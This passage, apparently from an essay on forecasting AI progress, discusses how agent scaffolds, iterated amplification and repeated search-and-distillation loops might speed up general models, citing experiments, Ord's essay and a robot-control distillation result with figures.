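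The 28-point difference excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the gap. Most importantly for absorption, Starace turned reasoning mode off for every model to limit costs. If models have learned to plan and check their work in a chain of thought, turning it off removed much of what would have made a planning scaffold unnecessary.

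An experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a scaffold can still improve the performance of even a recent model. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a small change to an agent's instructions that the researchers used unchanged on three benchmarks. It raised the average score in all four ARC-AGI-3 comparisons and in seven of eight on a set of mazes, but had small and mixed effects on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. It also increased token use. Another, more prescriptive set of instructions helped by spelling out procedures that the agent already had the information and tools to work out for itself. The researchers expect that stronger models may eventually work out such procedures without being told.

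The best scaffold change that Gundlach and colleagues found was also worth about two years of progress, though in cost. So a lag of one to two years is a reasonable starting estimate for a scaffold that adds a lot of computation, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as a constant, since the lag in ARC was about two months.

### Repeating search and distillation

So far, the lag has been the delay between one specialist and one generalist. A developer could also use search to improve a general model, train the model on the results, and search again with the better model. If every round worked, general models could improve faster than the history of separate specialists suggests.

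Paul Christiano proposed such a loop as a way to train AI safely on tasks that people cannot judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls it iterated amplification. In the amplification step, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. In the distillation step, the model learns to give the combined answer directly, so it can help with harder questions in the next round.

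The loop resembles expert iteration as used in AlphaGo Zero, except that AlphaGo Zero could learn from who won each game. OpenAI explains that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from the answers to simpler tasks. In principle, that could extend the loop to work that software cannot check, provided that people can divide the work into parts the current model can handle and that the combined answer is better than the one the model would give alone. The next model would learn any errors left in the combined answer. Christiano and his colleagues tested the method on algorithmic problems, which are much easier to divide up than most human work.

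In an essay for Forethought, Ord considers the same loop as a route to faster progress. A language model would reason at length about many problems, and a new model would learn to reach the same answers without the long reasoning. The new model could then reason at length itself, starting another round. Ord suggests that each round might take much less time than training a new base model from scratch. He takes AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept, since within 36 hours it surpassed the program that had beaten Lee Sedol.

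He also says the loop might fail for language models because it could level off quickly, need ever larger models to hold what the search finds, take too long in each round, or require years of engineering. AlphaGo Zero levelled off after 40 days, when its network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own search. Meta's failed attempt to make a model answer school mathematics problems without writing out its working is further evidence that the loop might fail.

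Secrecy would make the loop hard to follow from outside. Ord notes that a company could run many rounds before releasing anything, and that the EU's AI Act requires oversight of such a model only once the company deploys it. Lags calculated from release dates could then be badly wrong, because the company could have made the progress long before it chose to publish.

An experiment in robot control shows how the loop can stall after one round. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) describes a model that proposes several actions, a verifier that helps to choose among them, and training that distils the choices into the model. For one version of the model, the scores were:

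| | One proposed action | Search over several actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 83.2% | 90.4% |
| After distillation | 86.2% | 89.8% |

Distillation kept 3.0 of the 7.2 points that search had added. Searching with the distilled model did no better than searching with the original one, so a second round of distillation would have had no stronger teacher. Search added 3.6 points to the distilled model, half as much as before. If that halving continued and distillation kept the same share each time, successive rounds would add 3.0, 1.5, 0.75 points and so on, for a total of six. The model would approach 89.2%, just below the 90.4% that the first search had reached.

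One round is too little to establish such a pattern, and an earlier version of the model, with half as much training, gained more from searching again. The verifier may explain part of the difference, since it picked the better of two actions 82% of the time for the earlier version but only 73% for the later one. DeepSeek faced a similar problem when its proof generator's mistakes became harder to detect, and it spent more computation on checking to keep its verifier useful. For the loop to speed up general progress, the verifier has to improve along with the model.
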